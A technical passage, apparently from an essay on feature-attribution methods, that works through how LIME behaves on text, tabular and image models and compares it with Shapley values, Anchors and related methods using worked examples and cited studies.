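Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on such a model, using a Yelp review with 29 distinct words. LIME's weights matched the predicted weights very well at the default bandwidth of 0.25, which surprised them because the derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth. The match was also good at 0.35, and for a review with 52 distinct words. At 0.05, the predicted weights were consistently too large in absolute value.

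The match is good because two errors offset each other. The table shows what the factor of 1.36 should be at each bandwidth, calculated from the exact averages for a long document in which no word dominates.

| Bandwidth | Correct factor |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 (default) | 1.31 |
| 0.35 | 1.39 |
| Infinite | 1.60 |

Using the average H underestimates the factor, as Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge, because 1/√(1 − H) rises more and more steeply as H increases. At infinite bandwidth the factor should be 1.60. A finite bandwidth lowers it, and at the two larger bandwidths they tested it happens to be close to 1.36.

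At a bandwidth of 0.05, the copies that noticeably affect the fit have lost only a few words. The length of the list barely changes, so each word's weight is close to its plain contribution λ_j φ_j. The ridge penalty also reduces the weights, but only by about 2% for a 29-word review. In Mardaoui and Garreau's test with 50 copies at the default bandwidth, it would reduce them by roughly a fifth.

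### How LIME explains tables of numbers

Tabular LIME, the version of LIME for tables of numbers, works with ranges because a number cannot be deleted like a word. It divides each feature into p bins that hold equal shares of the training data, with p = 4 (quartiles) by default. To make an altered copy of the input, the software picks a bin uniformly at random for each feature, then draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution fitted to the training data there. The indicator z_j is 1 if feature j lands in the same bin as in the original input, and 0 otherwise.

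The copy's kernel weight is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that have moved to another bin, no matter how far. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default bandwidth ν as √(0.75d) for d features, so even a copy with every feature in a new bin has about half the weight of an unchanged copy.

LIME picks each feature's bin independently, so its copies lose the correlations in the training data. A copy might combine an age of 20 with 35 years of work experience. Drawing values only from the observed range prevents some errors. When Burger added ordinary Gaussian noise to five numerical features of census records, about 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations did no better.

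Independent bins make the theory simpler than it is for text. At infinite bandwidth, the weight of feature j is

β_j = p/(p − 1) · (E[f | feature j in the input's own bin] − E[f]).

This is the model's average output on copies that stay in the input's bin, minus its average on copies that leave it. The factor p/(p − 1) appears because the overall average E[f] includes the copies that stay. With four bins, the factor is 4/3.

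*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that the fitted weights approach these values, and derives a similar formula for finite bandwidths. As with text, the guarantee requires an impractically large number of copies. For ten features, an output between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, that number is about 10²⁰, but a few thousand were enough in the paper's experiments.

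### What the theory guarantees for tables

Tabular LIME gives a large-sample weight of exactly zero to any feature the model does not use. If the output does not depend on feature j, the output's average is the same in every bin of that feature, so the difference in the formula is zero. This holds at every bandwidth because the kernel weight is a product with one factor per feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* confirmed the result on a model of wine quality that did not use six of its input features. The weights of those six were zero apart from sampling noise.

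Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for text. It is false there, since words outside a conjunction get small negative weights. Text differs because the indicators of which words are present are correlated, while the bins of a table are independent.

For a linear model, the weight of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the mean of the input's bin and the average of the other bins' means. The bandwidth cancels out. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, so the bins are 0–20, 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80, and age has a coefficient of 1. A person of 70 gets a weight of 70 − 30 = 40, and a person of 50 gets 50 − 36.7 = 13.3. With an odd number of bins, this difference, and so the weight, can be zero for an input in the middle bin.

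The weights of different features are a poor guide to the relative sizes of their coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg used a simplified version of Tabular LIME to explain the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ in a table with ten features. The two used features got weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size. They advise against relying much on the sizes of the weights. The other eight features got zero, so this version correctly identified the features used, though at one particular bandwidth it can give a used feature no weight.

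*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also shows that explanations depend only on the bins into which the input falls. People aged 41 and 59 get the same explanation if their other features also share bins, while people aged 59 and 61 can get quite different ones. The paper suggests that this may explain why other researchers found LIME unstable for similar inputs. Because inputs in the same bins share an explanation, the surrogate can't match the model at all of them unless the model's output is constant there.

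### Trees that split inside a bin

A tree's output changes abruptly at a threshold, and the threshold need not coincide with a bin boundary. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if a person is over 50 and 0 otherwise, and the bins for age are as before. The threshold falls in the middle of the bin 40–60, so half of the copies in that bin get an output of 1. The overall average is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375, which gives these weights:

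| Age of the person | Average output in the bin | Weight of age |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 20–40 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 40–60 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 60–80 | 1 | 0.83 |

The tree outputs 0 for a 41-year-old because of the person's age. But LIME gives age a positive weight, which a user would read as evidence for an output of 1. It gives age the same weight for a 59-year-old, for whom the tree outputs 1. LIME therefore identifies the right feature but gives it the wrong sign for everyone between 40 and 50. Using more copies or a different bandwidth would not correct the sign, because the weight is the same at every bandwidth when a model depends on one feature.

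The result also depends on how the training data are spread within the bin. For the same tree, the bin's weight would be 0.57 if 90% of the values drawn between 40 and 60 were above 50, and −0.23 if only 10% were. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) show more generally that a linear surrogate on binned features loses the exact position of the model's decision boundary, and that someone could manipulate the explanation by altering the distribution of the sample.

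Trees with several features produce another artifact. Each leaf of a numerical tree covers a rectangular region, and by linearity the tree's weights are the sum of the weights for its leaves. Consider a tree that outputs 1 in a single region A, which fits inside one bin on each of d features. Let I be the probability that a copy lands in A once it has landed in those bins. At infinite bandwidth, feature j gets

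I/p^(d−1) if the input shares A's bin on feature j, and −I/((p − 1)p^(d−1)) if it does not.

The weight is positive whenever the input lines up with the region on that feature, however far away it is on the others. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows this with a tree trained on data with a single bump in two dimensions. LIME gave the first feature a large weight for an input near the bump, and also for two inputs far from it, where the tree's output was flat. Those two inputs were in the bump's bin on the first feature, and the kernel doesn't account for how far they were from the bump on the second.

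The paper regards this behaviour as undesirable, but not every such weight is an error. An input that lines up with the region may pass one of the two tests that the tree requires, in which case changing the other feature would change the output. The weight is then misleading about small changes to the input, but it reflects a real dependence. If the input shares the region's bin but fails the test, the weight can't be justified this way.

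According to the paper, alignment is rarer in tables with many features, and a kernel based on actual distances might reduce the problem. The bandwidth also matters for trees, though not for linear models. In *Regional Explanations* (2026), a slight change in bandwidth reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's weights for a random forest on credit data.

Trees that test for the presence of words avoid the problem of splits inside a bin, because a word's presence indicator records exactly what the tree tests and leaves no range of values to average over. Trees that compare TF-IDF values with thresholds lack this protection.

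More bins would make each one narrower, but a threshold could still fall inside a bin. Sokol and Flach instead propose using a small decision tree as the surrogate, which learns its ranges from the model's outputs. *LIMEtree* (2020) likewise calls quartile boundaries arbitrary and uses surrogate trees that learn their splits. In the age example, such a tree could place its split close to 50.

### Images

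For images, LIME fills the patches that it removes with their average colour or with a colour that the user chooses. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that for a linear model, the weight of a patch is the sum over its pixels of

coefficient × (original value − replacement value).

Unlike the TF-IDF result, this is exact at every bandwidth, because each patch adds a fixed amount to the output and replacing one doesn't rescale the others' contributions. A patch gets no weight if its replacement looks the same as the original, however large the model's coefficients are. The replacement colour can therefore determine whether LIME detects a patch. In an example from Sokol and Flach, a network identified an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. Filling all patches but one with their average colours lowered the probability only to 77%, while filling them with black lowered it to 9%.

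Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's explanations of real image networks, which are not linear, resemble a linear approximation built from gradients averaged between the original and the replacement image. They compared each method's top five patches by dividing the number of shared patches by the number that appeared on either list. The average score was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. For three large networks it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. The agreement does not extend to models such as random forests, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

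## Used features without weight, and unused features with it

A word weight is an average, and an average can be zero even when the word matters. Take a word j that the model uses and a word k that it ignores. For every copy that keeps j and loses k, LIME is equally likely to draw the same copy with the two words exchanged, and both have the same kernel weight. Pairing these copies in the earlier formula for β_j − β_k gives

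β_j − β_k = weighted average of [f(S with j) − f(S)],

where S is a set of words that contains neither j nor k. Each S counts in proportion to how often LIME draws "S with j", multiplied by that copy's kernel weight. The weight gap is therefore the average effect of adding word j. If the word raises the output in some copies and lowers it in others, the effects can cancel.

### Exclusive-or

Suppose a crude sentiment model flags a review as negative if it contains "bad" or "not", but lets it pass if it contains both, as in "not bad". This rule is an exclusive-or. With z_1 for "not" and z_2 for "bad", it is

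z_1 + z_2 − 2 z_1 z_2.

The review being explained contains both words, so the model outputs 0, and deleting either word changes the output to 1. The model uses both words in every sense of "use" except sufficiency, because it takes both words together to keep the output at 0.

By linearity, each word's weight is 1 from its own term minus twice the weight of a word in a two-word conjunction. At infinite bandwidth, the conjunction weight is 0.5, so each word's weight is 1 − 1 = 0. Adding "not" raises the output in half the relevant copies and lowers it in the other half. In a long review, every weight in the explanation is then zero, and the surrogate is a constant.

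The default bandwidth breaks the tie by giving more weight to copies that keep most of their words. In those copies the other word in the pair is usually present, so adding "not" lowers the output more often than it raises it. In a long document, each word in the pair gets a weight of 1 − 1.27 = −0.27. The sign is right for this review, and the weights are far larger than the sampling noise, so LIME finds the two words. But the surrogate accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the model's output. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, both weights approach −1, the effect of a single deletion.

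At infinite bandwidth, the effects also cancel in longer rules of this kind if the number of words tested is even. An example is a model that outputs 1 when a review contains exactly one or exactly three of four given words. The effects do not cancel if the number is odd. If a model outputs 1 when a review contains exactly one or all of three given words, each word gets a weight of about 0.2 at either bandwidth. A surrogate with a term for each pair of words could reproduce the two-word rule exactly, but LIME's standard surrogate has no such terms.

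### Weights that change sign with the bandwidth

Other interactions cancel at other bandwidths. Suppose "good" raises a score by 1 if "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.5 if "not" is present, so that the model is z_g − 1.5 z_g z_n. In a long review that contains both words, the weights are:

| Bandwidth | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.19 | −1.19 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.05 | −0.95 |
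| Infinite | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The weight of "good" passes through zero at a bandwidth of about 0.21. Near that value, LIME leaves the word out, even though deleting it would change the score by half a point. Either sign is defensible, because "good" lowers the score of this review but raises the average score over LIME's copies. A user who sees only one explanation can't tell which of these effects it reflects.

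A similar interaction could also explain the change of sign that Mardaoui and Garreau saw for the word "came". They did not trace the cause, but wrote that the default bandwidth "does not seem satisfactory in many respects".

### Cancellation in tables

When Tabular LIME explains a linear model, its simplified version can give a used feature zero weight at one particular bandwidth. The default version avoids this because bandwidth does not affect the explanation's weights for a linear model, but the number of bins can still remove features from the explanation. In an experiment in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10, changing from four bins to five moved every weight in the explanation of the same linear model close to zero.

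Interactions bring the bandwidth back in. Suppose a model flags a patient if exactly one of two readings is in the top quarter of the population, and this patient's readings both are. Once the kernel has weighted the copies, a reading stays in its own bin with probability

q = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−1/(2ν²))),

and each reading gets a weight of (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. The weights cancel at ν ≈ 0.67. With ten features, the default bandwidth is about 2.7 and the weights are 0.47. A user would conclude that each high reading counts towards a flag, though for this patient either one alone would cause the flag and the two together prevent it.

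LIME's default setting also fails if the thresholds move. If the model instead flags patients with exactly one reading above the median, each reading's weight is −0.01 for a patient with two readings in the top quarter. These weights are smaller than the sampling noise, which is about 0.016 with 5,000 copies, so LIME in effect misses both features.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* plotted the weights of four wine features for a trained model, and one of these also changed sign as the bandwidth grew. The paper recommends large bandwidths for this reason. It also states that all weights go to zero as the bandwidth does, which cannot be true of the large-sample weights if the bandwidth has no effect on linear models. The zeros in its plots more likely come from the ridge penalty, which the theory leaves out. With ten features and ν = 0.5, the kernel weights of 5,000 copies add up to only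 about 0.14, so a penalty with λ = 1 outweighs the data.

### A word that gets weight for nothing

The opposite error, in which LIME gives weight to a word that the model ignores, is easiest to see in a document of three distinct words. The model outputs 1 if words 1 and 2 are both present and ignores word 3. The bandwidth is infinite, and the sample leaves out the original document, as in the theory. LIME deletes one, two or three words with equal probability, which allows seven different copies:

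| Words kept | Probability | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | −1/18 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 0 | 5/18 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 0 | 5/18 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0 | −4/18 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/9 | 1 | 11/18 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/9 | 0 | 2/18 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/9 | 0 | 2/18 |

Let a be the weight of words 1 and 2, b the weight of word 3, and β_0 the intercept. The surrogate must match the model's average output over all copies, over the copies that keep word 1, and over the copies that keep word 3. Multiplied by 9, these conditions are

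9β_0 + 6a + 3b = 1,

3β_0 + 4a + b = 1,

3β_0 + 2a + 3b = 0.

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives a − b = 1/2, and the solution is a = 1/3, b = −1/6 and β_0 = −1/18. Word 3 therefore gets half as much weight as the words the model uses, with the opposite sign. At the default bandwidth, the three weights are about 0.59, 0.59 and −0.18.

Word 3 gets a negative weight because the only copy with an output of 1 lacks it. The original document contains word 3 and would also have an output of 1, but it is not in the sample. If LIME drew the original document as often as it draws each number of deletions, word 3 would get a weight of exactly zero at infinite bandwidth. The same would hold for any word a model ignores, whatever the model.

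The error shrinks quickly as documents get longer, because the original is then a smaller share of a complete sample. For a two-word conjunction in a document of d distinct words, each ignored word gets a weight of −1/(d(d − 1)) at infinite bandwidth, which is −0.011 for ten words and −0.001 for 30. Unused features are therefore not guaranteed zero weight in text, as they are in tables, but Mardaoui and Garreau note that for a conjunction these weights are at most of order 1/d when the bandwidth is large.

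Explanations of the exclusive-or are worst for very short texts. In a three-word document at infinite bandwidth, all three words get a weight of 1/3, including the one the model ignores. However, a three-word document has only eight versions, so a user can query all of them and doesn't need a surrogate.

### Sampling noise

In any actual run, every ignored word also gets some weight by chance. For the restaurant rule, this noise is roughly 0.01 with 5,000 copies, while the smallest weight of a used word is 0.20. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so using 50 copies would raise it to about 0.1. With some 30 ignored words, the largest chance weight would often exceed 0.2, making it comparable to the weights of "about" and "everything". This is consistent with the wide scatter that Mardaoui and Garreau saw with 50 copies.

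Even 5,000 copies may be too few if the relevant weights are small or nearly equal. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and recorded which words it selected. One classifier separated posts on electronics from posts on cryptography with 92% accuracy. LIME reliably chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one post, but for another it chose words with no evident connection to either topic.

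Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classifier seems credible for one post but not for the other. They judged the words by their meaning, but the classifier is naive Bayes, which has a coefficient for every word, so an odd word on the list may be one that the classifier uses. Repeating LIME can show that a word's place on the list is not due to chance, but it can't show that the model uses the word on real posts.

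### Copies unlike real text

Suppose a model's score rises by 1 when a text contains "refund" and has fewer than half as many distinct words as the review being explained. If no real review is that short, "refund" never affects the score on real reviews. LIME still gives it a weight of about 0.24 at the default bandwidth and 0.5 at infinite bandwidth, because many of the copies LIME makes by deleting words from the review are that short.

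Whether this is an error depends on the sense of "use". The model uses "refund" in the sense that the word changes its output on some possible texts, including some of LIME's copies. But the explanation would mislead a user who wants to know how the model treats customers' reviews. Hase, Xie and Bansal found that neural networks' outputs on unfamiliar texts depend partly on their random starting weights, so neural networks are likely to have accidental rules of this kind. Two networks that agree on every real review can therefore get different explanations.

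Burger's experiment on an income classifier, a random forest with six features, shows how much the choice of copies can matter. For each of the 250 people, the reference explanation used copies drawn from the 150 most similar real records. Other explanations of the same prediction used a fresh draw from those records, a version with each column shuffled separately, or LIME's own generator without bins. Burger then compared each surrogate with the forest on 50 similar real records that the fit had not used:

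| Source of the copies | Top feature differs from reference | Mean squared error | Copies flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records, drawn again | 8% | 0.0064 | 4% |
| Similar records, columns shuffled | 20% | 0.0066 | 5% |
| LIME's own generator | 90% | 0.0172 | 36% |

The same detector flagged 10% of ordinary real records. Redrawing the sample changed the top feature in only 8% of cases, so chance accounts for little of the 90%. Burger cautions that LIME's generator also spreads its copies more widely, so their lack of realism may not be the main cause. Shuffling is a cleaner test of realism because it breaks the links between features but keeps their values. It changed the top feature in a fifth of cases and left the error almost the same. The experiment does not show which top feature was right.

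The spread of the copies can determine which features LIME finds. Zhang and colleagues generated data with eight features, some of which divided the data into six regions, while others determined the label within a region. LIME's explanations of a random forest trained on these data mostly named the dividing features. For a point in one region, LIME found the three features that mattered there when the spread of the copies was reduced to a tenth. The forest very likely uses the dividing features too, so they are not false positives, but when the copies are widely spread, they displace the features that matter locally from the explanation.

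Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, choose copies more selectively. Starting from points near the input, their method searches for a small change that flips the model's label, then for another that flips it back. The two changed points lie on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary, and a linear classifier fitted to many such pairs approximates that boundary. Over 18 neural networks trained on tabular data, the average R² was 0.50 for LIME and between 0.83 and 0.91 for four versions of ABLE. For one network trained on forest-cover data, LIME scored 0.03 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.97.

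These scores overstate the difference because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on copies from its own neighbourhood. Theirs was small, and a linear model fits most functions better over a smaller area. In one comparison, on another network, LIME clearly outscored the best version, 0.95 to 0.87. Three of the four versions need the model's gradients, so they do not work on a black box. R² measures fidelity, which does not guarantee that the surrogate identifies the right features.

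### The impossibility theorems

The failures so far concern particular rules and settings. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions for an input sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from a baseline distribution, such as the training data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

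SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two claims about the model near an input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any decision based only on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

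specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution, because their behavior farther away compensates for the difference. For example, with a single feature, let the input be x = 0 and the baseline be uniform on −1 to 1. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both output 0 at the input and average 0 over the baseline, so completeness gives both an attribution of 0, even though one increases and the other decreases.

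The theorem applies only to model classes rich enough to contain such pairs, which include most neural networks but not linear models. It also assumes that features take a range of values and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest.

The theorem does not cover LIME for text, for two reasons. First, LIME's weights are linear in the model but not complete. For a two-word conjunction at the default bandwidth, they add up to 1.27, while the model's output differs by only 1 between the full review and an empty text. Second, presence indicators have only two values, so there is no range of values around the input to examine. Bilodeau and colleagues class LIME as a local method and treat local methods separately.

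This exemption does not give LIME a guarantee, because a similar construction works for it. For a document of d words, where d is at least three, fixing the model's output on the original and on every copy missing one word leaves its outputs on the empty copy and the d one-word copies free. Choosing those d + 1 outputs can give the intercept and the d word weights any values. LIME's weights therefore do not limit how deleting a single word can change an arbitrary model's output. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the weights can vary less, especially at the default bandwidth, where such short copies count for little in LIME's fit.

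To see how often real models behave this badly, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether each method correctly showed which way a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. LIME, with copies drawn close to the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets and no better on others, and no method did well on images.

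Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly about the behaviour of interest. They prove that this works if the model's output cannot change too fast, and calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, at least 90% of the time, whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark.

Testing words by querying the model directly takes less computation. To test whether a model uses "about", one can draw random copies and query the model on each copy with and without the word. For the restaurant rule, "about" changes the output in 17% of LIME's copies, so 25 pairs would miss it less than 1% of the time. For the exclusive-or, the output changes in every pair. The test detects the word even when averaging fails, because it counts changes in either direction instead of letting them cancel.

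### Are explanations informative only for simple functions?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if the model is already simple. Their definition of "informative" starts from the set of models that a user considers possible. The prediction reduces this set to the models that give the observed output, and the explanation reduces it further to those that would also get the same explanation. An explanation is informative if, for random samples of inputs, this second reduction has some chance of ruling out a pattern of outputs that was still possible. (An earlier version of the paper used a stricter definition based on how well the remaining models could fit random labels.)

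By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can have arbitrarily small leaves, so it can produce any outputs on a finite sample and still have the required SHAP values. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, because the slope at a single point can change without changing the outputs at any of the sampled points. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help.

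Günther and colleagues themselves prove that the conjecture has exceptions. A rule such as "every input in this box gets the same label" is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, provided it holds without exception. The nearest input with a different label is also informative, since everything closer must share the original label. But both depend on a claim about a whole region, and nobody can verify such a claim for an arbitrary black box with a finite number of queries.

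Günther and colleagues leave text to future work and mention LIME only as a variant of gradients, which does not describe its text version. Their definition can still be applied to that version, and whether the weights are informative depends on where the inputs are sampled from. If the inputs are altered copies of the review, LIME's exact weights are informative for any model, because there are only finitely many copies and no inputs between them where the model's output could change. The weights give little information, though, since 30 of them constrain about a billion possible outputs.

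If the sample instead consists of real reviews, the weights are uninformative for an unrestricted class of models. Any model with the observed prediction can be altered to give the same outputs on LIME's fragments as the model being explained. It then gets the same word weights, but its behavior on real reviews stays the same as long as none of them is also a fragment. Günther and colleagues give a similar example for SHAP, in which the data lie on a line and the attributions depend on the model's outputs off that line.

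This argument concerns what an explanation can establish with certainty. A trained model is not an arbitrary function, and one that responds to "awful" in fragments probably also responds to it in full reviews. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploration, and they leave probabilistic arguments to later research. Their objection is stronger when someone must rely on a single explanation, as in a loan dispute.

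Restricting the class of models restores the guarantees. SHAP becomes informative for trees of depth at most K, because such a tree has at most 2^K leaves, and fitting enough sampled points uses all of them. Gradients become informative if the model's slope cannot change too fast. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving users information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. Someone who can only query the model would have to trust that information.

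Simplicity alone does not ensure recovery, however. The exclusive-or is a tree of depth two. Within that class, its zero weights at infinite bandwidth rule out every single-word test and every conjunction, but they do not identify the two words. Recovery requires a different restriction: each word can only raise the output or only lower it, whatever other words are present. By the formula for the average effect, a word's effects then never cancel. At any bandwidth above zero, every used word that raises the output has a larger large-sample weight than every ignored word, and every used word that lowers it has a smaller one. Conjunctions, disjunctions, the restaurant rule and "good" without "not" all meet this condition, but a model in which "not" reverses the meaning of other words does not.

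## What Shapley values, Anchors and richer surrogates say about the same rules

At infinite bandwidth, LIME gives a conjunction and a disjunction the same weights and misses the exclusive-or altogether. Some of LIME's faults come from its sampling and kernel, while others affect any explanation that gives each word a single number. Applying other methods to the same rules helps tell these faults apart.

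### Shapley values

Start with an empty text and add the words of a review one at a time, in random order, recording how much the model's output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For word j, the formula is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [f(S with j) − f(S)],

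where S runs over all sets of words without j, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before j.

The formula uses the model's output on texts with missing words. The calculations below produce these texts by deleting words, as LIME does. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, instead averages the output over the values that the missing features could take.

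For a conjunction of p words, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the last word is added; for a disjunction, it rises when the first is added. Each word is equally likely to be in that position, so each has a Shapley value of 1/p. A word that the model doesn't use never changes the output, so its value is exactly zero.

For the restaurant rule, only the relative order of "food", "about" and "everything" matters, which leaves six orders. Adding "food" raises the output in the four orders where it is not last, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Adding "about" raises the output only when "everything" comes before it and "food" after it, which is one order in six, so its value is 1/6. The value for "everything" is also 1/6, by the same reasoning.

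Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend a quicker way to think about the calculation, which is to split each interaction's effect equally among its members. In the expansion z_1 + z_2 z_3 − z_1 z_2 z_3, "food" gets 1 − 1/3 and the other two words get 1/2 − 1/3 each. In the exclusive-or of "not" and "bad", z_1 + z_2 − 2 z_1 z_2, each word gets 1 − 1 = 0. Adding the first word raises the output by 1 and adding the second lowers it by 1, in either order.

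### The same regression with another kernel

Shapley values also solve a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee prove that they are the coefficients of a linear surrogate if the fit covers all possible copies, has no ridge penalty, and gives a copy that keeps s of the d words the weight

π = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)).

This weight is infinite for the empty text and the original, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. For a 30-word review, the copies that keep one word have a total weight of 1, as do the copies that lose one word. The copies that keep 15 words have a total weight of only 0.13. Unlike LIME's default kernel, this one gives nearly empty texts as much weight as nearly complete ones.

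The earlier formula for the weight gap still applies, because the new kernel also treats all words alike. For a conjunction, the numerator is the total weight of the copies that keep the rule's p words but lose one particular other word, which is (d − 1)/(pd). Dividing by the same quantity for p = 1 gives a gap of 1/p. The weights must also add up to 1, the difference between the outputs on the original and the empty text, so the words outside the rule get zero weight.

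Lundberg and Lee justify this kernel with two main properties. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model on the original document. Consistency requires that a word's weight not fall if the model changes in a way that never reduces the word's effect. They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions that have both properties and give absent features no weight.

LIME lacks both, as the earlier three-word document shows. At infinite bandwidth, its surrogate for the conjunction of words 1 and 2 outputs 4/9 on the original document, where the model outputs 1. Word 3 has no effect on this conjunction or on a model that always outputs 0, but its weight falls from 0 to −1/6 when the conjunction replaces that model.

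The regression is also a practical way to estimate Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared it with averaging over a sample of feature orders on two decision trees, one of which used only three of 100 features. The regression gave much more accurate estimates for both trees.

### What Shapley values fix and what they leave

Shapley values keep the total weight of a disjunction constant. A sufficient word gets 1 if it is the only one in the review, 1/2 if there are two and 1/3 if there are three, while LIME's total at the default bandwidth falls by half. This can improve the ranking of words. The score of the earlier model rises by 1 if the review contains "awful", "broken" or both, and by 0.4 if it contains "late". Shapley values give "awful" and "broken" 0.5 each and so rank them above "late", while LIME ranks "late" first. But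 a third sufficient word in both the rule and the review would lower each share to 0.33, and "late" would then come first with Shapley values too.

A list of the words with the highest Shapley values can still omit the words in a long conjunction. In the model that adds 3 points for each of ten words and 10 points when five others all appear, each of the ten has a Shapley value of 3 and each of the five has a value of 2. A ten-word list therefore omits all five, as LIME's does.

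Shapley values also lack the clues that LIME's default weights and intercept give about the type of rule. An "and" rule and an "or" rule over the same words get identical weights, however many words there are, and the intercept is the output on the empty text, which is 0 for both. As with LIME, the weights don't show which words belong together. If the rule requires either "not" with "bad" or "very" with "good", each of the four words gets 1/4.

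Shapley values are zero for the exclusive-or because of the same properties that make them attractive. The model outputs 0 on both the original and the empty text, so the weights must add up to 0. The ignored words get zero weight and the two used words must get equal weights, so their weights are also zero. LIME finds these words at its default bandwidth only because its weights don't have to add up to 0.

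Enouen and Liu prove more generally that SHAP can settle every question about a class of models only if no model in the class contains interactions. As a practical test, they suggest training an additive model (a sum of functions of single features) on the same data. If it is as accurate as the black box, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. But the test is a poor check on rare cases. An exclusive-or of two words that seldom occur together would hardly affect accuracy, yet both words would still get a SHAP value of zero in a review that contains them.

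### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace the weights with a rule. They were concerned that users would apply LIME's weights to the wrong texts. In one of their examples, "not" has a positive weight because the sentence contains "not bad", and a user might then expect "not" to be positive in other sentences too. An anchor is a set A of the document's words that nearly guarantees the prediction:

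Pr(f(z) = f(x), given that z keeps the words in A) ≥ 0.95,

where x is the document and z a random altered copy. Ribeiro and colleagues call this probability the anchor's precision, but "reliability" avoids confusion with the share of listed words that the model uses. Among the sets that pass, they prefer those that apply to the most texts, and in practice they look for a short one.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) analyses how the default Anchors software treats text. The software in effect replaces each occurrence of a word outside the anchor with a placeholder independently, with probability one half. The paper's theory assumes an exhaustive search that finds the shortest sets of words that pass and picks the most reliable of them.

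They prove that for rules with the same form as the restaurant rule, this search returns only the word that suffices alone, here "food". Keeping "food" guarantees an output of 1. If each word occurs once, keeping only "about" gives that output in three-quarters of the copies. Keeping both "about" and "everything" would also guarantee it, but that set is longer.

The table compares the two methods, again with each word occurring once:

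| Rule | Shapley values | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| "slow" and "cold" | 0.50 each | both words |
| "awful" or "broken" | 0.50 each | either word |
| "food", or "about" with "everything" | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | "food" |
| exactly one of "not" and "bad" | 0 each | both words |

Anchors therefore separates "and" from "or" and finds the exclusive-or, while Shapley values do neither. But it misses "about" and "everything", so its recall for the restaurant rule is one-third. Lopardo and colleagues call this result satisfying because the method is meant to find the smallest sufficient rule. Lopardo and Garreau, in their comparison of the two methods, point out that all three words seem important for the decision. An anchor is therefore a poor guide to which words the model uses, although it does show which words are enough for this prediction.

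The exclusive-or result also depends on the exhaustive search. The basic search that Ribeiro and colleagues describe adds one word at a time, choosing the word that makes the set most reliable. For the exclusive-or, each word on its own has a reliability of one-half, including the words the model ignores, so the first choice is arbitrary and the anchor may contain filler words.

### A word that disappears when it is repeated

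Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. Lopardo and Garreau then repeated "very" and ran the default software 100 times on each version. The anchor usually included "very" when the word occurred four times, but usually omitted it when it occurred five times.

The cause is the separate coin toss for each occurrence. If "very" is outside the anchor and occurs m times, at least one occurrence survives with probability

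1 − 1/2^m.

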